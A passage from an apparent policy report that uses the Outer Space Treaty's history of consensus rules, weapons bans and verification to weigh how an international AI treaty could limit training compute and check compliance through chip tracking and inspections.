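At ITU conferences, each member state has one vote, and proposals pass by a simple majority of those voting. Delegates prefer to reach agreement without a vote and usually do. Sandler notes that the ITU has the clear decision procedures that the space treaties lack, though its mandate is narrow. Holdouts are probably more willing to compromise because they could lose a vote, and because a country that blocks a rule against radio interference may suffer the interference itself.

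Votes on more political subjects have gone badly. In 2012 an ITU conference in Dubai revised a treaty on international telecommunications and, near the end of the meeting, voted on a disputed passage. The United States, Britain and many others refused to sign the treaty, and only 89 of the 144 states entitled to sign it did. After COPUOS had failed for years to agree on principles for satellites that broadcast television directly to homes, the General Assembly adopted a text in 1982 by 107 votes to 13. The United States, Britain and Japan were among the 13, and the principles did not bind them.

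These cases are the best argument for consensus. A majority can adopt a text, but it cannot make a powerful state join a treaty, and the Soviet boycott showed that such a state may refuse even to attend. According to Martinez, COPUOS members remain determined to keep consensus despite what went wrong in 2026. Other decision rules lie between unanimity and one vote per state. The satellite organisation Intelsat, for example, weighted votes by investment.

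### Sandler's proposal for turning agreement into law

Sandler thinks space governance has a different problem. States agree on many points, such as the need to limit debris and avoid collisions, but have no practical way to make those points binding. A new treaty would have to settle too many disputes at once. Customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as law, is disputed even on lunar mining, where it has developed furthest. Guidelines from COPUOS are only recommendations.

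His solution is to add a Conference of the Parties to the Outer Space Treaty, a regular meeting of its members like those in many environmental treaties. The plan would rely on a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between its parties about what it means. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests. If the conference agreed that due regard includes safe disposal of dead satellites, a voluntary guideline would become part of the meaning of a binding treaty without a US Senate vote. In a 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions of such conferences can count as agreements of this kind.

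The proposed conference would be hard to create. The most direct way is to amend the treaty, but Sandler writes that no amendment has ever had realistic support. A majority of the parties would have to accept an amendment, and it would bind only those that did. Sandler admits that the parties could in principle treat COPUOS decisions as binding interpretations without creating a new body. They haven't done so, which suggests that some states like the guidelines partly because they are voluntary. If every guideline became law, states might agree to fewer.

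The conference would also work by consensus, so one or two countries could still block its decisions, as Sandler concedes. He cites the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, which only "took note" of its main text because a few states objected. His proposal could change the legal status of what states agree on, but it would not help them much in reaching agreement.

It is more useful as advice to people drafting a new treaty, who can include a regular conference from the start instead of adding one later by amendment. They could also give the conference a way around vetoes on technical matters. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the parties first seek consensus on tightening limits for chemicals the treaty already covers. If they fail, they can adopt a new limit by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the limit binds every party.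 An AI treaty with a compute threshold would need a similar rule to keep lowering the threshold.

### The AI talks so far

The UN's new AI bodies have avoided deadlock mainly because they have had little to decide. The scientific panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations, so governments have not had to bargain over any. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Global Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", and the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. Camelli and de Mooij would like the Dialogue to produce a roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate, including a common framework for testing frontier models. That would make the Dialogue more useful, but its 193 members could block agreement on the annexes.

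Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) warned in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by Chatham House in March, that the UN's consensus process could reduce AI agreements to the weakest terms every country will accept. Critics had already said this of the Global Digital Compact. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better procedures would help much while the United States and China both put national advantage first. They expect serious rules only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse caused by AI, and cite the nuclear safety agreements that followed the Chernobyl disaster. They therefore recommend that governments agree on red lines and prepare treaty texts before a crisis happens.

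The Outer Space Treaty supports their advice on preparation, since the 1963 declaration was ready when it was needed. It is weaker support for waiting. The superpowers negotiated in 1966 because they could see a Moon landing coming and wanted rules before it happened, not because an accident in space forced them to. AI has no deadline as easy to recognise. Experts disagree about which capability would be the equivalent of a landing and when it will arrive, so governments can always tell themselves there is time.

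The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, show how slow consensus can be on AI. States have held them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out the elements of an agreement and report to a review conference in 2026, but didn't decide what kind of agreement it would be. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments agreed to start developing the rules, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). They gave the experts two more years to draft the text and left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

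Frustrated governments could leave the forum and write a stronger treaty among themselves. Some did this with landmines in 1997, and more than 150 states joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. That treaty still did a lot of good, because many of the countries that joined had mines to give up. Frontier AI is concentrated in far fewer countries, so an agreement on training runs that left out the United States and China would cover only about a tenth of the world's top computing power.

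### Verdict

Consensus brought rivals into the space negotiations, and it can do the same for AI. The Soviet Union stayed away from a committee that could outvote it but joined one that decided by consensus, and a new AI body can offer the United States and China the same protection. Governments negotiated the Outer Space Treaty quickly in 1966 under conditions that AI lacks. They controlled nearly all space activity and had agreed on the main principles three years earlier. Consensus failed to keep the space rules up to date, and AI is changing faster than space activity did, so an AI treaty should allow a vote on technical limits when the parties can't reach consensus. Sandler's conference was never tested in space governance.

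## Choosing what to prohibit in a technology with peaceful and military uses

The Outer Space Treaty deals with weapons only in Article IV, which has two paragraphs. The first covers all of outer space, while the second, which is much stricter, covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies. In 1967 both superpowers had military satellites in orbit, but neither had a base on the Moon to give up.

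### Article IV, clause by clause

Under the first paragraph of Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, states may not place objects carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install such weapons on celestial bodies, or station them in space "in any other manner", which would cover a bomb circling the Sun. The paragraph restricts only where these weapons may be, so it does not stop a state from building the same bomb and keeping it on the ground.

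The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty did not define weapons of mass destruction. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that people usually take the term to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The drafters also did not ban missiles that only pass through space, although a long-range missile spends most of its half-hour flight there. Conventional weapons in orbit remain legal, as do satellites that spy, guide bombs or carry military messages.

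The second paragraph of Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, but allows military personnel to do scientific work. Two of the three Apollo 11 astronauts, for example, were Air Force officers.

Governments disagreed about what "peaceful" meant. The United States took it to mean non-aggressive, so a spy satellite could be peaceful. Soviet lawyers said it meant non-military, and Soviet diplomats called American spy satellites illegal until about 1963, by which time the Soviet Union had its own. The Space Studies Institute points out that the word "exclusively" in the Outer Space Treaty's phrase "exclusively for peaceful purposes" applies to celestial bodies and presumably not to Earth orbit. This counts against the argument, which some analysts still make,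 that the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes rule out all weapons in space.

States' conduct also counts against them. On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States now has "on-orbit space control weapons" but refused to describe them. Smith (2026), in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*, reports one expert's guess that they are jammers, which block satellite signals without creating debris. The United States is also developing interceptors that would attack missiles from orbit. Article IV allows both kinds of weapon.

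### A weapon that stopped short of a full orbit

An ordinary long-range missile sends its warhead up in a high arc, which radar can detect from thousands of kilometres away. In the 1960s Soviet engineers built the fractional orbital bombardment system, which would put a warhead into orbit only about 150 kilometres up, then fire a braking rocket to bring it down before it completed a full orbit. It could approach the United States from the south while American warning radars faced north, but it was less accurate than an ordinary missile and carried a smaller warhead.

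The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, revealed the system on 3 November 1967, less than four weeks after the Outer Space Treaty came into force. He said it did not break the treaty because the warhead would not complete an orbit. This was a generous reading, since an object moving at orbital speed is arguably in orbit as soon as its engine stops. But the tests carried no nuclear warheads, and McNamara probably did not want to accuse Moscow of breaking such a new treaty.

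The Soviet Union put the system into service and eventually had 18 launchers. The second SALT agreement, signed in 1979, closed the gap by banning "fractional orbital missiles" by name. The United States never ratified it, but the Soviet Union retired the system in 1983. China, which was never bound by SALT, tested a weapon in 2021 that flew a similar path and released a glider.

### Why a ban on space weapons stalled

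China and Russia proposed a much wider ban to the Conference on Disarmament in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Their draft treaty would prohibit placing any weapons in space, and using or threatening force against other parties' satellites. To cover cases like the Soviet missile, it would count a weapon as "placed" in space even if the weapon followed only part of an orbit.

Defining a weapon was harder. The 2008 draft covered devices specially made or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects, so whether a device counted depended on its maker's purpose. In 2020 an American servicing craft docked with an ageing communications satellite and took over its steering, which added years to the satellite's life. Two years later a Chinese craft towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way. Either craft could in principle do the same to a working satellite without the owner's consent,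 yet neither would be a weapon under the draft if it had been built for servicing. A definition based on what a craft can do would ban repair satellites too.

The draft also left states free to build and test ground-based anti-satellite missiles. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile a year before proposing the treaty. The United States objected to this omission and to the lack of a way to check compliance.

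Adding anti-satellite missiles to the ban would have created another problem, because they are nearly the same as missile defences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that both need the same motors, guidance and control systems. A missile that can carry an interceptor 2,000 kilometres can lift it about 1,000 kilometres straight up, high enough to reach many satellites. A satellite can even be easier to hit than an incoming warhead, because its path is predictable. Governments that want missile defences therefore suspect that any limit on anti-satellite missiles would also limit their defences.

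Russia has also promoted a simpler promise, not to be the first to put weapons in space. The military alliance it leads repeated this promise in November 2026, according to Sputnik's *集安组织成员国坚守承诺 不首先在太空部署武器* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russian state media. But the promise no longer restrains anyone once another country has put weapons in space, and Meink had announced the American weapons two months earlier.

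### Banning tests instead of weapons

States had already banned one dangerous act in space. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the resulting radiation damaged several satellites, including American ones. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in space, in the atmosphere and under water. The negotiators did not have to define a space weapon, and distant instruments could detect an explosion. Nobody has set off a nuclear explosion in space since. The superpowers kept testing underground, so they gave up less than it might seem.

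A destructive anti-satellite test is also easy to recognise. A missile climbs from the ground, hits a satellite and leaves fragments that other countries can follow by radar. Four states have done this to their own satellites:

| Test | Height of the satellite | Trackable fragments | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | About 860 km | More than 3,000 | Most are still in orbit |
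| United States, February 2008 | About 250 km | About 170 | All fell within two years |
| India, March 2019 | About 280 km | About 130 | Almost all fell within three years |
| Russia, November 2021 | About 480 km | More than 1,500 | Most fell within three years |

Radar can usually track pieces larger than about 10 centimetres, and each test also made many smaller ones. Thin air drags low fragments down, while higher ones can stay in orbit for decades. The Russian test forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to shelter in their capsules.

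In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to nine with nine abstentions. China and Russia voted against, as the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) notes, and India abstained. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union. Of these, only the United States had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile.

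The United States gave up very little by making the pledge. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* points out that the country has not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, and that no American law requires this restraint. Under the pledge it can keep its missiles, test them against an empty point in space and use them in a war. At UN talks in July 2026, some states objected that a ban on tests was too narrow because it would not cover development, deployment or use. The objection is reasonable, but states have failed to limit those activities since the 1970s. The Federation of American Scientists' essay argues that blowing up a real satellite has little military value, so governments could stop doing it without giving up missile defence.

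No state has carried out a destructive anti-satellite test since Russia's in 2021. The pledge not to conduct them may have helped by making such tests less acceptable. But 11 years also passed between the American test in 2008 and the Indian one in 2019, before the pledge existed, so the current pause may have other causes.

### Four things an AI treaty could ban

An AI treaty could ban a kind of system, as the Chinese-Russian draft would ban a kind of object. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a protocol that would prohibit developing AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist. Identifying such AI in advance is difficult because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Governments with a promising model would also have a strong incentive to call its risk moderate. The word "superintelligence" is a poor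 basis for a ban now that the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

A limit on compute avoids most of these arguments because it applies regardless of purpose. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a proposed international threshold of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. The lower figure is ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act and close to those in South Korea's AI law, a Chinese standards framework and a draft bill in the US Congress.

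Those thresholds mostly determine which models need closer attention, and do not ban anything. The Strategic Foresight Group, the think tank behind the proposal, would also cover a model only if it had shown abilities well beyond those of earlier models, which would exempt large but harmless ones. But nobody would know whether a model was covered until its developer had trained it, so the combined threshold suits a rule about releasing models better than a ban on building them.

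*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes something closer to a ban. Above a compute threshold, developers would need audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The draft treaty on superintelligence mentioned earlier is stricter and would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the lower figure in the proposed band.

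Governments could instead leave the technology alone and ban certain uses, such as letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Or they could ban outcomes. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, proposes binding rules only for loss of control over frontier systems and for the misuse of AI to cause biological, cyber or military harm. Its model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left other banks to national regulators. Few governments would defend the outcomes on its list, which should make agreement easier. But as with the limits on behaviour discussed earlier, other states can respond only after a breach. ICT4Peace's rules would also apply only above a threshold of compute and capability, so governments would still face the problem of setting one.

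### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

A prominent recent attempt to limit a use of AI came from a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes him saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

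The first promise would cover a drone choosing where to fly, while the second might cover only the start of a large attack. "Involved" is also vague, because an officer who approves 500 targets in ten minutes is involved in each decision but has little control over it.

China's account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but the report does not mention military decisions. The two presidents also issued a declaration with President Putin that day. Its full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers nuclear risks but does not mention AI. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans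 in charge of military AI* (2026).

Presidents Biden and Xi were more precise in 2024, when both governments reported that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding is broader, and could become more useful if officials wrote it down. For now it is closer to the 1960s argument over "peaceful", a word each side could accept because each defined it differently. A wider agreement looks unlikely soon, judging by Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published on the day of the meeting.

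### One AI ban worded four ways

Governments that want to stop AI systems from disabling power grids could write the ban in any of the four forms, but each would have a gap that space negotiators would recognise.

| What the ban covers | Possible wording | How a state could get round it | Similar case in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of system | No party shall develop an AI model designed to attack power grids. | Build a model that finds security flaws and say it is for defence | Satellites that can repair or disable others |
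| Compute | No party shall allow a training run above 10^26 FLOP. | Stop at 9 × 10^25, then start a "new" run from the same weights | The Soviet missile that stopped short of a full orbit |
| A use | No party shall let an AI system attack a power grid without human approval. | Have an officer approve a long list of targets at once | The argument over "peaceful" |
| An outcome | No party shall allow an AI system under its control to disable another country's power grid. | Prepare the attack and keep it for a war | Anti-satellite missiles that states keep but do not test destructively |

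The first wording, a ban on models "designed to attack," is the worst because power grid owners and attackers want the same model for finding flaws. The ban would catch only a state that admitted it built the model to attack.

Drafters could fix the second wording by explicitly covering the known workaround, much as negotiators did with the fractional orbital missile. They could count all the compute that went into a model, including earlier training of the same weights and any larger model whose answers the developer used to train it. The limit would still stop a huge model meant for medical research and miss a small one that was very good at breaking into control systems.

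The use ban would be stronger if it required a named officer to examine and approve each target separately. Drafters could extend the outcome ban to preparations, so that planting hostile software in another country's power grid would break the rule even before it caused a blackout. The targeted country might find the software but would often struggle to prove who put it there.

None of these repairs would bind a state that refused to join, as China, Russia and India have refused to join the pledge on tests.

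The test pledge also suggests looking for AI acts that are visible, hard to reverse and dangerous to the country that commits them. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is perhaps the nearest match. Everyone can see it happen, nobody can recall the copies, and criminals can use them against the publisher's own country. But unlike debris, published weights are useful to researchers and companies around the world, so many governments would oppose a ban unless it covered very few models.

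### Verdict

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was never seriously tested, because missiles on the ground could do the same job. The one time the Soviet Union saw a clear advantage in using orbit, it built a weapon that the ban's wording did not cover. Attempts to ban space weapons in general failed, largely because the same equipment can be peaceful or hostile, a problem that is worse for AI. The 1963 ban on nuclear explosions in space worked, but outsiders can detect an explosion much more easily than a training run or a covert cyberattack. The pledge against anti-satellite tests was never put under pressure either, because the states most likely to test again did not join. Of the four bans considered for AI, a limit on total training compute is the hardest to evade by claiming a peaceful purpose. Drafters could add bans on a few acts that outsiders can see.

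## Checking that states comply

The Outer Space Treaty gives no state the right to inspect satellites in Earth orbit, where its ban on nuclear weapons matters most, as Porteous (2025) points out in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*. The treaty's one inspection clause, Article XII, covers stations, equipment and spacecraft on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Visits are subject to notice and reciprocity, on terms the superpowers settled in 1966. No state is recorded as having used the clause, and there has been little to visit, since the only people who have landed on the Moon are Americans.

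States have checked compliance with the Outer Space Treaty through national technical means, which are their own monitoring systems, such as satellites and radar. This was good enough in 1967 because one hidden bomb in orbit would have made little difference to the balance of power.

### Why Kennedy accepted a ban without inspection

When President Eisenhower proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in space in 1960, he wanted the UN to verify it. In 1962 President Kennedy asked a secret committee to study the idea. Its members came from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran America's spy satellites and was itself secret until 1992. Porteous uses declassified records to describe their objections. Foreign inspectors near American spacecraft might learn what the spy satellites could do. Inspectors might also miss a small warhead before launch,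 and the United States could not detect one in orbit. The committee unanimously advised against any ban on weapons in space.

Kennedy overruled the demand for inspection. In a July 1962 memo he questioned whether the United States had to insist on inspection on every subject, and asked what its own instruments could detect. The Soviets also disliked inspection, as the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev privately admitted to Raymond Garthoff of the State Department in September 1963. Garthoff told him that Washington would not insist on it, and Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko soon publicly proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution against them in October.

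The US military planned its own inspector, Program 922, which would have sent a non-nuclear interceptor close to a suspicious satellite, possibly with a detector for nuclear material. The program lost its funding during the Vietnam War and never flew. The United States had two nuclear-armed anti-satellite systems, but one could not reach above about 370 kilometres and the other needed 36 hours of tracking data before launch.

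### What senators heard in 1967

General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators asking about the treaty in March 1967 that the United States needed to develop ways to detect and verify bombs in orbit. Eight months later, after the Pentagon had revealed the Soviet fractional orbital missile, Senator Strom Thurmond quoted this testimony in *The Orbital Bombing System* (Thurmond, 1967) to argue for a larger missile defence.

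Vaynman and Volpe found that American analysts were confident of spotting a bomb in orbit. The accounts are easier to reconcile if the analysts were thinking of a large force. A single warhead might escape notice, but putting hundreds in orbit would take many launches and probably some tests. One of Kennedy's advisers thought there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit.

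Wheeler's testimony also helps explain why the Senate consented anyway. He said the United States had to be able to deal with orbital weapons "with or without a treaty". Rejecting the treaty would not have made Soviet satellites easier to inspect. Orbital weapons also added little to what missiles on the ground could already do, so a small Soviet violation would hardly have helped Moscow.

American officials have since made this reasoning a general standard. The Aerospace Corporation (2024), a US research centre, explains that the American policy is to seek "effective" rather than perfect verification. In practice, this means detecting a significant violation early enough to respond.

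The ban was also narrow, which left less to check. When one senator asked about an idea for a satellite that would light up Vietnam all night, Goldberg replied that the treaty would not affect it. The exchange appears in *Weapon of Mass Destruction*, from the Japanese space agency JAXA.

The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit whatever their purpose. In June 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was considering nuclear-armed missile defences in orbit. According to The Space Review, the State Department concluded internally that these would break the treaty, partly because nobody could tell a defensive nuclear weapon in orbit from an offensive one. An inspector would therefore have had to check only whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon, but no inspector could get close enough to do so.

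### Three inspection schemes that nobody built

The oldest idea for checking compliance is to inspect objects before launch. In January 1957, nine months before Sputnik, the United States proposed international inspection of tests of objects sent into space. That August it joined Britain, France and Canada in proposing a technical study of how this would work. The Soviet Union was ahead in large rockets, and in 1958 it offered to discuss space only together with the removal of American bases abroad. By 1988 the positions had reversed, and the Soviet Union proposed an international inspectorate with permanent teams at every launch site. The United States, which was developing missile defences in space, did not take up the proposal.

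There were only about 120 orbital launches a year at the time, so inspectors would have cost little. The main obstacle was secrecy, because to rule out a hidden warhead, an inspector would have had to look inside the payload, and many payloads were spy satellites.

In 1978 French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, which would use satellite images to check compliance with arms agreements and follow crises. Under a three-stage plan worked out by UN experts, the agency would first interpret images from countries' satellites, then run its own receiving stations, and finally launch its own satellites.

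The experts estimated that the full agency would cost well under 1 per cent of the world's annual military spending, though 1 per cent of that spending was several times the UN's regular budget. Neither superpower supported the plan. They had the best spy satellites and little wish to let an international body check their claims. Commercial satellites later provided some of what France had wanted, and today anyone can buy detailed pictures of a missile base. The agency would have had trouble monitoring weapons in orbit, because its satellites would have pointed at the Earth.

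In the 1980s, Canada studied a system called PAXSAT to address that gap. One version would have flown close to other satellites to study their shape, heat, antennas and engines. The designers reasoned that a satellite's job affects how engineers build it, so a craft meant to chase and destroy others would probably carry more fuel than a weather satellite and have different sensors. They concluded that countries other than the superpowers could build PAXSAT with civilian technology.

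PAXSAT would have required a small fleet of specialised satellites, along with launches, ground stations and replacements. Canada intended the fleet to verify a multilateral treaty on space weapons, but the Conference on Disarmament never negotiated one. American military satellites have been approaching others in high orbits to inspect them since 2014, but the United States operates them for its own purposes, not on behalf of an international institution.

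### Russia's suspected nuclear satellite

In February 2022 Russia launched a satellite, Cosmos 2553, into an orbit about 2,000 kilometres up, where radiation is strong and very few other satellites operate. Russia said it was testing how equipment withstood radiation. In February 2024 the White House said Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and American officials soon said the weapon was nuclear. President Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space. In May Mallory Stewart, a State Department official, said the radiation around Cosmos 2553 was too weak for the accelerated tests Russia described.

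The United States and Japan took the matter to the UN Security Council. Their draft resolution repeated the treaty's ban and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. On 24 April 2024, 13 of the council's 15 members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia argued that the council should oppose all weapons in space. Its own draft to that effect failed in May, with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention.

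Russia's veto was suspicious, since the American draft resolution mostly restated what Russia had already accepted in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. But the veto proved nothing about what Russia was building, and the resolution would not have provided for inspections to find out.

Radar still gave outsiders some information about Cosmos 2553. In April 2025 the satellite-tracking company LeoLabs told Reuters that the satellite appeared to be tumbling, so it may no longer have been working. But radar cannot show whether a satellite carries a nuclear warhead. Cole's Newsweek article *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* quotes the Russian nuclear weapons expert Pavel Podvig as saying that the United States eventually found nothing nuclear on Cosmos 2553.

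The allegations became more urgent in November 2026. A new US Defense Intelligence Agency report described a nuclear-armed Russian satellite in development (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). On 23 November, three German news organisations reported that Russia might launch such a satellite, Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. Russia had supposedly kept the finished satellite near Moscow for several years and could launch it within 60 days.

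Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher at Stanford, examined the German reports the next day in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* (Lewis, 2026). He found that they seemed to rest on intelligence warnings from early November that some NATO countries had shared. The reports said that Russia "could" launch the satellite, that Western services assumed it intended to, and that it apparently planned to, so Lewis could not tell how confident the original analysts had been.

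The Kremlin dismissed the reports (The Moscow Times, *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch*, 2026). Podvig called the evidence "extremely thin" and told Newsweek that keeping a nuclear weapon in orbit was not the best way to attack satellites. He is right about the public evidence. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence, but they can't publish much of it without revealing how they got it, so other governments have to decide whom to trust. *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* (Gohd, 3 December 2026) describes another loss of information, though Russia would hardly have mentioned a warhead in a register entry.

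Russia has a plausible motive. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) argues that Moscow sees destroying American satellites as part of its plans for nuclear war. A November 2026 study by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton, which Cole describes, modelled the damage from a one-megaton nuclear explosion about 480 kilometres above the South Atlantic. In the model, electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field disabled roughly 98 per cent of satellites within a week, and the drifting wrecks produced about 20 collisions within two years.

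An attack on satellites may need only one weapon, which undermines the reasoning that made the ban acceptable in 1967. At the time, American officials could tolerate failing to detect a single weapon because an attack on American cities from orbit would have needed many more to change the balance.

Porteous proposes adding inspections in orbit, with agreed safe distances, detectors for nuclear material and advance notice of nuclear-powered spacecraft. She thinks the remaining obstacles are political. She is probably too optimistic about the detectors, because radiation falls with the square of the distance, so a detector at 100 metres receives one ten-thousandth of what it would at one metre. An American scientific satellite picked up gamma rays from Soviet reactors in orbit in the 1980s, but a running reactor emits far more radiation than an idle warhead.

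The Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification* warns that verification becomes mere monitoring if nobody acts on a violation. Even if an inspector with better detectors had found a bomb on a Russian satellite in 2024, Russia could have vetoed any response by the UN Security Council. Other states could still have responded outside the Council, and firm evidence would have helped them act together.

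### The trade-off between checking and spying

The problem Kennedy's committee faced affects arms control generally. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an agreement needs enough transparency to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. For some weapons, no level of transparency meets both conditions, so states go on arming even though both sides would save money by stopping.

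Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq shows that the fear can be justified. American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections there to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 the United States bombed some of those services.

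States may also oppose verification to protect companies' secrets. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information.

Intrusive inspection is possible when both sides want it enough. Under the first START treaty, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, each country could keep inspectors around the clock at certain facilities in the other. The inspectors could examine any vehicle or container leaving the site that was big enough to hold a missile or other item the treaty limited. Both countries also promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. But access depends on political relations. Russia halted inspections under a later treaty, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing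 Western support for Ukraine.

Technology can sometimes let inspectors confirm one fact without seeing the rest. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on a way to check whether a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. A detector measured the radiation, a computer compared the result with agreed limits, and the inspector saw only a pass or fail light. Each side had to be sure that the other had not tampered with the device. The experts built prototypes, but governments never put the system into use.

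### What outsiders can see of a training run

A training run has no equivalent of a rocket's exhaust, which satellites can detect from thousands of kilometres away.

| Stage | Satellite launch | AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| Building the equipment | Satellites can see factories and launch pads, but not inside them | Satellites can see large data centres under construction, and chip sales leave records |
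| Final preparation | The rocket stands in the open, with its payload under a cover | Workers install chips indoors, but power lines and cooling equipment are visible |
| Start | Infrared satellites see the exhaust almost at once | Power use and heat may rise, as they would for other heavy computing |
| Operation | Radar and telescopes can follow the orbit and any manoeuvres | Power use gives a rough upper limit on compute, but not its purpose |
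| Result | The object stays in orbit or falls back to Earth | The developer has a file of weights that outsiders cannot see |

Suppose that an agreement limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP, and that a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of full speed, the chips together perform:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

The chips reach the limit after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site draws around 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Another government could hardly miss a site that large, but it could not tell from the site's total electricity use whether the chips had been training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the climate.

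A smaller site could also reach the limit by running for longer. Ten thousand of the same chips would need about 290 days and 14 megawatts. The finished weights are easy to hide because a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive.

An agreement that relied only on national technical means could therefore restrict the building of very large data centres, but not what happens inside them. Governments could strengthen it with little extra effort by promising, as START's parties did, not to interfere with monitoring, and by agreeing to declare such data centres and not to disguise them.

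### How inspectors could check a compute limit

Researchers who think AI agreements are verifiable usually point first to chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so inspectors could use factory records to list new chips and check where they went.

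Inspectors would then need to know what the chips had done. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on. Developers would declare their large training runs and keep enough data to repeat parts of them. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check that each chip's records matched a declared run, and repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the developer had described it truthfully.

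Sampling works because a large run has to use many chips. If a country has 10 million listed chips and 1 per cent of them are working on a forbidden run, the chance that n random checks will miss them all is about 0.99ⁿ. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one after 300 checks, and a 99 per cent chance after 460. This assumes that the list is complete and that nobody can falsify the records.

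*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A government trying to cheat would have to defeat all six. Even if the hardware missed a violation, one engineer could leak it, just as defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme when no inspector could.

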